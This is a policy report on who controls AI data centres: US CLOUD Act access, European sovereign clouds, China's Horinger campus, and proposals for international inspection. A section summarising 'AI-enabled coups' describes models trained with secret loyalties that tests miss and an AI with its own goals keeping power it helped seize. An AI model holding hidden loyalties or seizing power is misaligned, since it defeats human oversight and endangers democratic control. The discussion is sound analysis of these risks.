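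Covington's review also exposed a gap in what Microsoft knows about its own sites. One follow-up step is to examine how the company handles employees' security clearances outside the United States. An engineer with a foreign government clearance may know what a customer is doing but be forbidden to tell managers. Microsoft doesn't say that this happened in Israel, but it plans clearer guidance for staff and has opened an anonymous channel for reporting concerns.

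### The question in the French Senate

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, the senators asked about data that Microsoft handled for UGAP, a purchasing body that serves schools and town halls. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that they asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's explicit agreement, and he said he could not.

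Carniaux was describing a legal duty and did not admit that Microsoft had handed over any French data. Nobody has shown that it handed over a French public body's data. Corine de Bilbao, who heads Microsoft France, told the National Assembly's inquiry under oath in May 2026 that the company had never disclosed a French public customer's data to any foreign authority. She said there had been one case involving private companies in three years.

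The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, then asked whether Microsoft must hand over data once a judge has approved a request and all appeals have failed. De Bilbao talked about court challenges and encryption, and eventually offered a written answer. Amazon's representative called the question hypothetical. Google's representative said his company complies with judges, whether German, Chilean, American or French. Chatelain took Microsoft's and Amazon's evasions as a yes. That is a reasonable reading, since a company that refused a final order would be in contempt of court.

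By then Carniaux had left Microsoft. Latombe said the company had dismissed him days after his Senate testimony and that its boss had called his reply a stupid answer to a stupid question. De Bilbao denied any link between Carniaux's departure and the hearing.

### How the CLOUD Act works

The law behind the senators' question is the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act of 2018, which grew out of a dispute over a Microsoft site in Europe. In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won on appeal, but Congress passed the Act while the case was before the Supreme Court.

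A request for a customer's files now goes roughly as follows:

1. Investigators go to an American judge. To get the contents of files or messages, they normally need a warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that the data contain evidence of a crime. They can get basic account details with less.
2. They serve the order on a company that provides communications, storage or computing to customers. The company must be within the reach of American courts, which can include a European company with enough business in the United States.
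3. The company has to produce whatever is in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored. Data in Paris count if the American parent company can get at them.
4. The company may try to send the investigators to the customer instead, and may warn the customer unless the court forbids it.
5. The company can object. It can argue that the order is too broad, or ask the judge to weigh the foreign country's interests against America's, a principle that lawyers call comity.
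6. If the judge upholds the order, the company must hand over what it has. The Act does not require a company to be able to decrypt its customers' data.

The Act also lets a company object to an order for a foreign customer's data, but this is of little use in France. The company has 14 days to show that the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and that disclosure risks breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with Washington. Britain and Australia have such agreements, while the EU has been negotiating one since 2019. Microsoft therefore has to rely on the vaguer comity argument to protect European companies' data. Under the EU's privacy law, a foreign court order is not enough by itself to justify a transfer, so Microsoft could have to break either American or EU law.

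Foreign governments can use the agreements to make requests to American companies only for serious crimes, but an American warrant can concern lesser ones. De Bilbao was therefore wrong to tell the inquiry that the Act covers only serious crimes, such as terrorism or child abuse. She correctly said that the Act doesn't give the authorities general access to a cloud company's data.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act separately lets US intelligence agencies order American companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the programme as a whole instead of each target, and the orders are secret. Google's witness said that his company may publish figures only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500. Amazon's witness said that no request of any kind had led it to give the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside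 the United States. Latombe found this hard to believe, because it would mean that the laws achieved nothing. But investigators may get most of what they want from personal accounts, in which case few businesses would be affected.

Model weights that a developer keeps on a cloud company's machines are also customer data, so a warrant could probably cover them if they were evidence of a crime. The developer can protect stored weights by encrypting them and keeping the key, but the chips can run the model only with decrypted weights. To protect the weights while the model runs, the developer would have to rely on "confidential computing", hardware that hides data from the machine's operator even during use. Amazon says its Nitro system stops its own staff from reading customers' data. If so, Nitro protects the weights both from Amazon and from an American warrant served on Amazon.

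### Obtaining data, ending a service, stopping the machines

In Europe, people often discuss American control over cloud companies as a single "kill switch", but it consists of at least three different powers:

| Power | Who has it | Authority | Notice | What the customer can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obtain data | American investigators, through the operator | Warrant or intelligence order | Possibly none | Keep its own encryption keys; rely on the operator to object |
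| End a service | The US government, through the operator | Sanctions or another order | None required | Ask to be taken off the list, sue, or change supplier |
| End a service | The operator | Terms of service | Whatever the contract says | Dispute the decision or change supplier |
| Stop the machines | The operator's staff; the host government | Control of the site; local law | Varies | Go to a local court or move its work |

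Someone with one of these powers doesn't necessarily have the others. A CLOUD Act warrant lets investigators copy files, but the customer's service keeps running. Khan lost his account, but the sanctions did not entitle anyone to read his mail. Microsoft ended the Israeli subscriptions without looking at the stored data. None of the three involved switching off a data centre, nor did the American order that caused European users to lose access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

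A host government's strongest power is over the physical site. Milward told MPs that the infrastructure Microsoft builds in Britain "is not on wheels". A European government could stop Microsoft from removing the machines and might pass a law to take them over. But if the US government ordered Microsoft to stop serving a country, that country's government, like G42 in Abu Dhabi, would struggle to find engineers who could run the system.

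### The "sovereign" clouds

American companies have responded to these worries with a range of products:

| Offer | Owner | Technology | Claimed protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's EU Data Boundary | Microsoft | Microsoft | Stores and processes customers' data in Europe |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | Amazon | Separate sites, run only by European staff |
| Bleu | Orange and Capgemini | Microsoft | No physical connection to Microsoft's public cloud |
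| S3NS | Thales-controlled joint venture | Google | Google has an observer's seat but no vote |

The EU Data Boundary, which Microsoft completed in 2025, determines where data are stored, but the American CLOUD Act applies wherever they are. Amazon launched a separate European cloud in January 2026 and says the service could keep running even if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. That would help if a cable broke or American staff lost access. But Amazon still owns the business, so an American court or official could issue an order to the parent company, which would then have to argue that it had no technical means of complying.

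Bleu and S3NS go further by putting French companies in charge. Both are part of SecNumCloud, a French scheme in which the national cybersecurity agency certifies clouds for sensitive data. Google's witness said the company itself could never qualify because it is American. S3NS received its certificate in December 2025, after five years of work. The certificate lasts three years and covers about 30 services, but not office software such as email and word processing.

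These French companies still depend on American technology. If the US government banned Google from supplying updates, Thales could presumably keep running the software it already had, but security flaws would accumulate and it would not get newer AI services. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that sovereign products give customers more control but often change the form of their dependence on foreign suppliers without ending it.

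Customers may also find the change difficult. According to Latombe's *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, the French Senate has passed a bill that would extend the state's rules on protecting sensitive cloud data to local authorities. A Senate committee had narrowed the bill, partly because some authorities would struggle with the cost and the technical work.

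### Gigafactories and the Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU also wants large AI sites of its own. In April 2025 the European Commission published a plan for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, supported by a €20 billion investment fund. By that summer the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest.

A gigafactory of that size would be useful to European developers but would have much less computing capacity than the largest American sites. If its chips were as fast as H100s, it would have 7% of the capacity Colossus 2 will have in late 2026. With chips like those planned for Stargate UAE's first phase, which average about 3.6 times the speed of an H100, it would have about 24%. American companies will also have built more by the time a gigafactory opens.

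On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, which is meant to address Europe's shortage of data centres and its dependence on a few foreign cloud companies. European companies had about 29% of the European cloud market in 2017 and their share has fallen since, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

The European Commission's proposal would require member states to assess how much foreign control they can accept in the cloud services they buy for critical public work. It sorts those services into four levels, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. Each level has its own requirements for European ownership and location, intended to keep non-EU companies from running the most sensitive work, as Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty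 Are You Buying?* describes.

The four levels would mainly affect what governments buy. They would give Bleu and S3NS a protected market and might persuade investors to pay for more European sites. But they would not stop a private company from renting American-owned machines in Europe or let the Commission shut down any data centre. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the text before it becomes law. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) still described it as a proposal in August.

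### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

The EU can already take an AI model off the European market under its AI Act of 2024. The act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and has stricter rules for those that pose a "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such a risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it. At full theoretical speed, the 471,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle at the end of 2025 could do that many 8-bit operations in about three hours. A real training run would take longer, but a frontier model easily exceeds the threshold.

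Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents from a developer, test the model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If that isn't enough, it can restrict the model in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers apply to the developer that offers the model in Europe, regardless of where it trained the model. The Commission could make Anthropic withdraw a model from France even though the machines are in Indiana. It could not use them to close a data centre in France where a developer was training a model for sale only in Asia. The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to protect the "physical infrastructure" from attack, so the Commission can ask how secure a site is. But the duty falls on the developer, and the Act doesn't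 authorise officials to take over the site or cut its power.

### Location, ownership and chips

Governments may mean different things by "compute sovereignty". Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, divide the idea into three levels: how much AI computing is on a country's territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip suppliers. They studied nine cloud companies with about 70% of the world market and found that a country can look sovereign at one level and dependent at another.

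Microsoft's site in the Netherlands is Dutch at the first level and American at the second. Stargate UAE is Emirati by location and probably by ownership, but its chip supply is American. New Carlisle is American at all three levels. Few other countries could match that, because a small number of cloud companies own the sites and one supplier provides nearly all the chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

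A country that attracts foreign data centres gets a more secure supply of computing, but it has to provide the electricity, water and land. Owning the data centres costs far more, and almost no country can make the chips.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48% of them by value of investment. This is a first estimate, and investment is only a rough guide to computing capacity. Still, the figure suggests that the US government could use orders to American companies to influence about half of the data-centre capacity built abroad.

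Neither study's categories fully cover software. S3NS has a French owner and French staff, but Google wrote much of the software it runs. Khan's case was also more about software than hardware, because he needed a working email account rather than a particular server.

### Would local ownership have changed the outcome?

Suppose that a European company with no American business had owned and run the services in all three episodes.

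Khan would probably have kept his email if a European company had provided it. The sanctions directly bind Americans, and Proton, a Swiss company, was willing to take him as a customer. But foreign companies sometimes comply too, because they fear losing access to American banks and customers. The Associated Press reported that Khan's bank accounts in Britain had also been blocked, and a cautious European email company might have made the same choice as those banks. The Cloud and AI Development Act might not have helped, because the ICC is an international court and not a member state's public service.

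A French cloud company with no American parent or business would normally be out of reach of a CLOUD Act order, so Carniaux's counterpart there could have given the senators a much better answer. He still could not have promised that no foreign authority would ever get the data without France's consent. The EU's 2023 rules on electronic evidence let authorities in one member state order a cloud company in another to hand over data, wherever it stores them. French senators would probably find a German order, made under a legal system France helped to write, less alarming than one from Washington.

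Local ownership matters least in the Israeli case. A Dutch operator could have had the same ban on mass surveillance and enforced it sooner, later or not at all. Microsoft acted after press reports and complaints from employees and the public, and a smaller company with less reputation to protect might have felt less pressure. For the Israeli unit, any outside operator was a risk, whether American or Dutch, and it could have avoided that risk only by owning the machines and keeping them in Israel.

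If a French AI developer moved from Microsoft to a French cloud company, American officials would find it harder to cut off its service or demand its model weights, but the French company could still end the contract. The developer could reduce that risk by buying its own chips. It would then need American approval for any chips that Washington decided to restrict, and the site housing them would still depend on the French grid.

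## Horinger and China's computing hubs: how a state directs its sites

Europe has land for large AI sites but depends on American operators and chips. China depends on them much less at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei owns a large data centre and fills it with chips it designed itself. The site has no American operator, so the US government can't stop it by giving an operator orders. The Chinese government has a great deal of power over Huawei and a national plan for where such sites should go. But no site built under the plan is anywhere near the size of Colossus 2, and private companies are building many of the largest projects in Inner Mongolia.

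### What Huawei has built

Most of what outsiders know about the campus comes from satellite images. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, on land where villages used to stand. The northern zone has few cooling towers on its roofs, so it probably doesn't hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Three of them seem to be running, since the images show coloured "ghosts" left by moving fans.

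Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts current power use at only 170 MW. That figure leaves out the fourth building, which Epoch expects to open in December, and assumes that servers fill 76% of the racks, the reported rate for the whole Horinger New Area. At that rate, all four buildings would use about 217 MW (76% of 286 MW). Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two checks on the estimate, a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators, and both are roughly the right size.

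The number of chips is much less certain, because satellite images don't show them. Epoch estimated which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened, and assumed those chips were installed there. This gives about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C has about 0.76 of an H100's capacity, so the site would have about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

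Cottier and Bye put Colossus 2 at about 14 times Horinger's capacity. With Epoch's newer figure of 1,475,000 H100e for Colossus 2, the ratio is 18. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

The gap in electricity is smaller. Colossus 2 has about seven times Horinger's power, but its chips deliver more computing per megawatt. Huawei gets about 480 H100e per megawatt at Horinger, while Oracle gets about 1,240 at Abilene, so Huawei needs about two and a half times as much electricity for the same amount of computing.

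Horinger is probably not China's largest AI site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a campus elsewhere in Inner Mongolia has 123,000 H100e, only 8% of Colossus 2's capacity, and speculates that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses it. But a country's largest site is a poor guide to its total capacity. By August Horinger had used about 11% of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold, so most were elsewhere.

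### The hub plan and its incentives

In 2022 the Chinese government launched "East Data, West Computing", a programme that sends computing work from crowded eastern cities to regions with more land and energy. Inner Mongolia is one of eight national hubs, according to China Daily's *Hohhot's role key in 'East Data, West Computing' strategy* (2026). Other hubs are close to big cities such as Beijing and Shanghai, so not all the work goes west. The original target was 300 exaflops (300 billion billion operations a second) of national computing capacity in 2025, according to Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025). In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an opinion supporting the Horinger cluster in particular, according to China Daily (2025).

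Horinger has 62 data-centre projects at various stages, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería a los* (2026). Local officials say more than 80% of its computing capacity serves Beijing, about 400 km away. A round trip through optical fibre takes about four milliseconds, which is fast enough for nearly all inference.

The state does much of its steering through price. Cao Zhanwei, a local Communist Party official, said that data centres pay about 0.36 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. The area's average temperature of 6.7°C also lowers cooling costs. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly offer large sites electricity subsidies of up to 50% if they use domestic chips, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*.

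Such a subsidy would not quite cancel out the inefficiency of Huawei's chips, because an operator that needs two and a half times as much electricity at half the price still pays 25% more. But electricity is a small part of the cost. At Cao's price, 170 MW would cost about $75 million a year, just over 1% of the $6.4 billion that Epoch estimates the site cost to build.

Officials can also refuse a project. Under published national rules, a project that would use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year must normally pass an energy-conservation review before construction starts. Horinger's running buildings could use about 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year on computing alone, 300 times the threshold. A 2024 national action plan requires new data centres in the hubs to use no more than 1.2 units of electricity in total for each unit that reaches the computers, a limit that is easier to meet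 in cold regions.

Beijing also wants data centres to get 80% of their power from renewable sources by the end of the decade, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Cao said Horinger's data centres already get more than 85% of their power from green sources, so this target favours Inner Mongolia too.

The government has more direct influence over companies it owns. People's Daily's *A glimpse of Horinger data center cluster in N China* (2023) shows sites belonging to Huawei and to the state-controlled China Telecom, China Mobile, Bank of China and Agricultural Bank of China. The Communist Party chooses the heads of the four state-controlled companies, so it can get them to invest in a hub without offering a subsidy.

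State investors also back private operators. VNET, a private data-centre company, announced its Ulanqab campus at a signing ceremony with the city government and Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings. Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings is part of a state-owned group that had bought a large stake in VNET.

### Published rules and reported instructions

Anyone can read the hub plan and the energy rules. Beijing's policy on foreign chips is harder to establish, because the most important parts are known only from press reports:

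| Measure | Evidence | What remains unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hubs, and support for Horinger | Published plans and a State Council opinion | How much the plan changed each company's choice |
| Energy review | Published rules | How officials weigh individual projects |
| Only domestic AI chips in new state-funded data centres | Two unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters | Wording, exceptions and penalties |
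| Nvidia hardware only in overseas operations | Press reports | Which companies received the instruction |

Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* summarises a Reuters report on the third measure, which reportedly applies to any new project that has received state funds. Because state banks, telecom companies and local governments are so involved in the hubs, the measure could cover a large share of new sites. A developer using only private money would fall outside the instruction as reported, but might still hesitate to ignore the government's preference.

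The fourth measure conflicts with an American rule, so a company that obeyed both governments could not use Nvidia's H200 chips anywhere. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, American regulators require Chinese customers to use the H200 only inside China, while Beijing has told technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad.

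Nvidia's results fit these reports. The company told investors it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, and it sold none of its H20 chips there in one quarter of 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. But American export controls also reduced its sales, so the figures can't show how much of the fall Beijing caused.

Both governments have issued orders in private, but what happened afterwards differed. The US Commerce Department sent its order against Claude Fable 5 as a private letter. Anthropic then described the order in public, a customer sued, and members of Congress questioned the official responsible. China's chip instructions became known through unnamed sources, and companies that received them have had little reason to complain openly.

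### What an operator must do for the authorities

Three published laws give Chinese officials access to operators and their data:

- The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it.
- The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies that run networks to give technical help to the police and state security agencies when they protect national security or investigate crimes.
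- The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when those agencies collect data for the same purposes.

These duties could cover model weights and customers' files at Horinger. The Data Security Law requires agencies to follow a "strict" approval procedure, but not to get a judge's consent. American investigators normally need a judge's warrant for stored files, though intelligence agencies don't need one for each target under Section 702.

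The intelligence law also lets officers requisition buildings when their work requires it, but they must return them and pay compensation for any loss. The Defense Production Act no longer gives the US government such a power. The Chinese power is meant for intelligence operations, and using it to take over a company's AI business would stretch that purpose. Officials who wanted to stop a site could more simply tell Huawei to shut it down or have the grid company cut off its electricity.

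A separate rule bars companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without Chinese approval. Unless China approved, Huawei would have to break Chinese law to obey an American order for a customer's files at Horinger, and it has far more to lose in China than in the United States.

Observers disagree about how much these laws matter in practice. The laws contain phrases such as "in accordance with law", and the intelligence law lets people report officers who abuse their powers. An operator could use these provisions to resist an improper demand, but it would be complaining to the same state that made the demand. The texts set out what officials may ask for, but not how often they ask or whether anyone has refused.

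### Too many buildings and too few chips

The plan has attracted more projects than Chinese chipmakers can easily supply. Ulanqab alone has almost 90 planned data centres, according to a CNN report summarised in Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*. Ulanqab competes with Horinger, which is also in Inner Mongolia, and the region competes with Guizhou and Gansu. Each local government has its own reasons to want the investment, whether or not the country needs another site.

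Tencent, which owns China's largest messaging service, estimated that Chinese computing centres use their AI processors less than 30% of the time on average, according to ABC Color. Xiao Liangpeng, who heads the computing company Xuanwu Zhisuan, said his company avoids this by installing only the capacity customers have ordered, plus 10% for peaks. Sinolytics found that many sites in western China still do general computing and storage instead of advanced AI work.

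Servers fill about 76% of the racks at Horinger, but installed servers can still be idle, so Tencent's 30% estimate doesn't measure how many buildings are empty. It also doesn't prove that China wastes more computing than the United States, because there is no equally broad figure for American sites.

China has both idle processors and a shortage. The idle ones may be old, poorly connected or in the wrong place, while developers want large groups of new ones. The government is trying to join scattered data centres into one network, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers*. That would help a company find spare machines for inference but would help much less with training.

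Companies can build data centres faster than Huawei can supply the chips for them. In August the energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab with a planned capacity of 2 GW and room for a million AI processors, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). By the end of March, Huawei had sold only about 907,000 of its 910C chips to all customers. Envision called the campus the world's largest by output, but it based that claim on what the campus could hold and did not say how many chips were installed.

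The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it working. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. But it expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing as Huawei from each gigabyte by then. These forecasts imply that Nvidia's computing output in 2028 will be about 100 times Huawei's.

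The shortage is already affecting DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, which plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, at a site in Inner Mongolia. Huawei may make only a few hundred thousand of them this year, so the order could take more than a year to fill, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*. Epoch's projections imply that each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so the whole order would add about 78,000 H100e, roughly what Horinger has today.

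Huawei's fifth AI building at Horinger, which Epoch expects to open in early 2028, is due to use the same family of chips. Huawei therefore supplies DeepSeek and also competes with it for chips. Whoever decides which orders Huawei fills first has power over Chinese AI developers, and outsiders don't know how much of that decision Huawei makes alone.

### Chinese developers on foreign machines

Chinese companies can get around the shortage by renting machines abroad, particularly in Malaysia. The DayOne Nusajaya site there has almost three times the power in use at Horinger.

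Nobody has published a reliable total for these rentals. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses press releases and earnings calls to set a range, from the capacity Chinese customers have openly rented to all the capacity cloud companies might offer for rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot enforce its own policies unless cloud companies check their customers' identities.

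Renting data centres abroad weakens Beijing's control over the site, but not over the developer. Chinese officials can give orders to a company's managers in Beijing, but they can't cut the power to a Malaysian data centre or send police into it. The Malaysian government can do both, and Washington can pressure the operator or restrict its chip supply. If Beijing really has told companies to keep their Nvidia hardware overseas, it has accepted this loss of control to build up Huawei at home.

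### Is China's control unified and America's dispersed?

The Global Times, a state newspaper, presents Ulanqab as proof of China's "institutional advantage" in carrying out a national plan. The plan clearly matters, but the companies in the article also wanted cheap land, cheap electricity and a cool climate. Private developers choose American sites for similar reasons.

Horinger's data centres belong to state telecom companies, state banks, Huawei and smaller private firms. The grid around them belongs to a company owned by the regional government, not to the national grid operator. The "China" category in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not mean government ownership. In the United States, a handful of hyperscalers own most of the AI computing, but data on who owns China's chips is too limited to show which country's ownership is more concentrated.

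The claim is stronger for legal authority. In Texas the governor had to rely on agencies with their own powers, and in Memphis residents took xAI to court. Two American courts reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. A Chinese operator has much less chance of stopping the central government in court. Local opposition is also weaker, and CNN found no public opposition to data centres in China. But a commentary outlet linked to Inner Mongolia's official press has warned that they put pressure on water in a region with only about 2% of China's supply.

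The US Commerce Department got Claude Fable 5 withdrawn worldwide within hours, despite America's courts and separate agencies. Whether Beijing could act faster is unknown, because there is no well-documented case of it shutting down a large AI site. Chinese officials may never have needed to, or they may have settled the matter with a private call to the operator.

Satellite images show construction and cooling, but not the customers, their contracts or officials' instructions. Even the basic figures are hard to reconcile. Local authorities report 146,000 petaflops of AI computing in the whole Horinger New Area, but don't specify the numerical precision. (A petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop.) Epoch estimates that Huawei's campus alone has 160,000 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 80,000 in the more precise 16-bit arithmetic. The campus would account for about half of the area's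 reported total if officials used the 16-bit measure, but would exceed that total if they used the 8-bit one.

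## Proposals to put large sites under shared control or outside inspection

Someone would have to go inside a site like Horinger to find out which chips it holds and what they compute. Some researchers want international inspectors at every large AI site, and others want several governments to own the sites together. In September 2026, two American developers promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

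All these proposals are easier to carry out if there are few large sites, because a few sites are easier to count, guard and inspect, and to shut down if an inspector finds something wrong. But if the strongest AI runs at a few sites controlled by a few people, those people could misuse it without anyone else's agreement.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, set out the second worry in detail. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

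1. Anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed help from many soldiers, police officers and civil servants, who could refuse.
2. AI that is more capable than people in most fields could do much of this work.
3. Whoever builds or commands such AI could make it loyal to one person. A head of state might do this openly, with robots that obey only him, or a developer might train in a secret loyalty that tests miss.
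4. A few people in a company or government could have the strongest systems to themselves for a while, and use them for hacking, planning and designing weapons.
5. So a very small group could take power, even in an established democracy.

History supports the first step. The Moscow coup of August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

The second step is a prediction. A model in a data centre can't use physical force by itself, so the plotters would need an army with many autonomous weapons, or would have to gain so much power through hacking, money and persuasion that they hardly needed force. Armies are buying more autonomous weapons, but nobody knows how far plotters could get without them.

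One of the many engineers who work on a frontier model might also reveal a secret loyalty, but that protection weakens as developers hand more of their research to AI. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to control it while it did so, so an AI with its own goals could keep the power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it makes a coup attempt even more dangerous for everyone else.

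Competition is the best reply to the fourth step. Five different companies own the chips at the five largest American sites, and every developer has competitors. But this protection would disappear if one developer got far ahead, or if a government merged the leading projects.

The number of independent people in charge of data centres matters more for stopping a plot than the number of buildings. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of six sites, which belong to Amazon, SpaceXAI and a smaller cloud company, Fluidstack. Each owner could cut the power to its sites if it discovered a plot by someone at the top of Anthropic. If the UAE splits its planned campus into five sites and G42 runs them all, a plotter at G42 would need no more accomplices than with a single site.

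Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing access to the strongest systems among several parties. Outsiders would need to see inside the company or the site to check most of this, so inspection could help with both misuse and secret loyalties. It would help much less if the inspectors answered to the people who ran the site.

### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

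*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered an early draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much more detailed, with 15 articles of treaty text and a commentary on each. MIRI is a non-profit that worked on technical AI safety for most of its history and turned towards policy in 2023, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

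The draft is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The argument for it is that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt lasting decades. Many people reject that estimate or that conclusion, but the draft is still useful for understanding what controlling every large site would involve.

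It sets four numerical limits:

| What it limits | Level | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips in one cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The cluster must be in a declared, monitored facility |
| A training run | More than 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model | More than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Banned |
| A training run | More than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned |

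Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. A single rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips would exceed the limit, and Horinger has about 5,000 times as much.

The limits on chips and on training fit together. At half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s perform

16 × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second.

A small unmonitored cluster would reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Its operator could therefore break the approval rule in a week, but would have trouble completing a banned run.

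Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, according to Epoch's newer figure. At half speed, it would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 11 minutes. Inspectors there could not wait until a run was under way to judge its size, so the draft requires developers to get approval before starting.

The ban would stop all frontier training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. The EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk only at ten times the limit, and still allows models above that threshold. Under the draft, the largest sites could keep running existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medicine.

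Scher and colleagues also want to ban research on better training methods, although they say such bans are normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a developer would need only 1/81 as many operations. Sixteen H100s could then do in nine days what now takes them two years, and inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. This argument for a ban is strong if the limits are meant to last for decades, but weaker if they are only a pause of a year or two.

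### What inspectors would do

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would gather its covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their machines into a larger building and use them remotely. Anyone moving chips later would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

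A developer planning a run between the two thresholds would go through these steps:

1. It reports the run in advance, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the operations needed.
2. Staff of a new international technical body examine the code and data under supervision. They may do so at the site.
3. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the run uses only approved techniques. Both must agree in writing before it starts, and neither may take data away.
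4. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities.

Inspectors would also watch the chips that weren't being used for training. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check whether the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what the machines were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

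Staffing the largest sites with inspectors would be fairly easy. About 30 known sites had more than 100,000 H100-equivalents by mid-November 2026, according to Epoch AI's figures and projected opening dates, and all but two were in the United States. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five employees, so one American and one Chinese inspector at each of 30 sites would require about 300 people. Small clusters would be much harder to cover. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

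Inspectors would also have trouble telling training from inference. Training normally needs much faster links between chips, so inspectors could allow only slow cables at a site meant to run finished models. But in reinforcement learning, a common kind of training, the model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the good ones. Producing those answers is inference and can take up much of the computing.

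The draft also relies on an assumption from August 2025, that existing models were not good enough for running them to advance AI research much. Developers now use their models for far more of that research. If the assumption no longer holds, inspectors would have to know what the models were working on as well as whether anyone was training them. The draft says this could be very hard.

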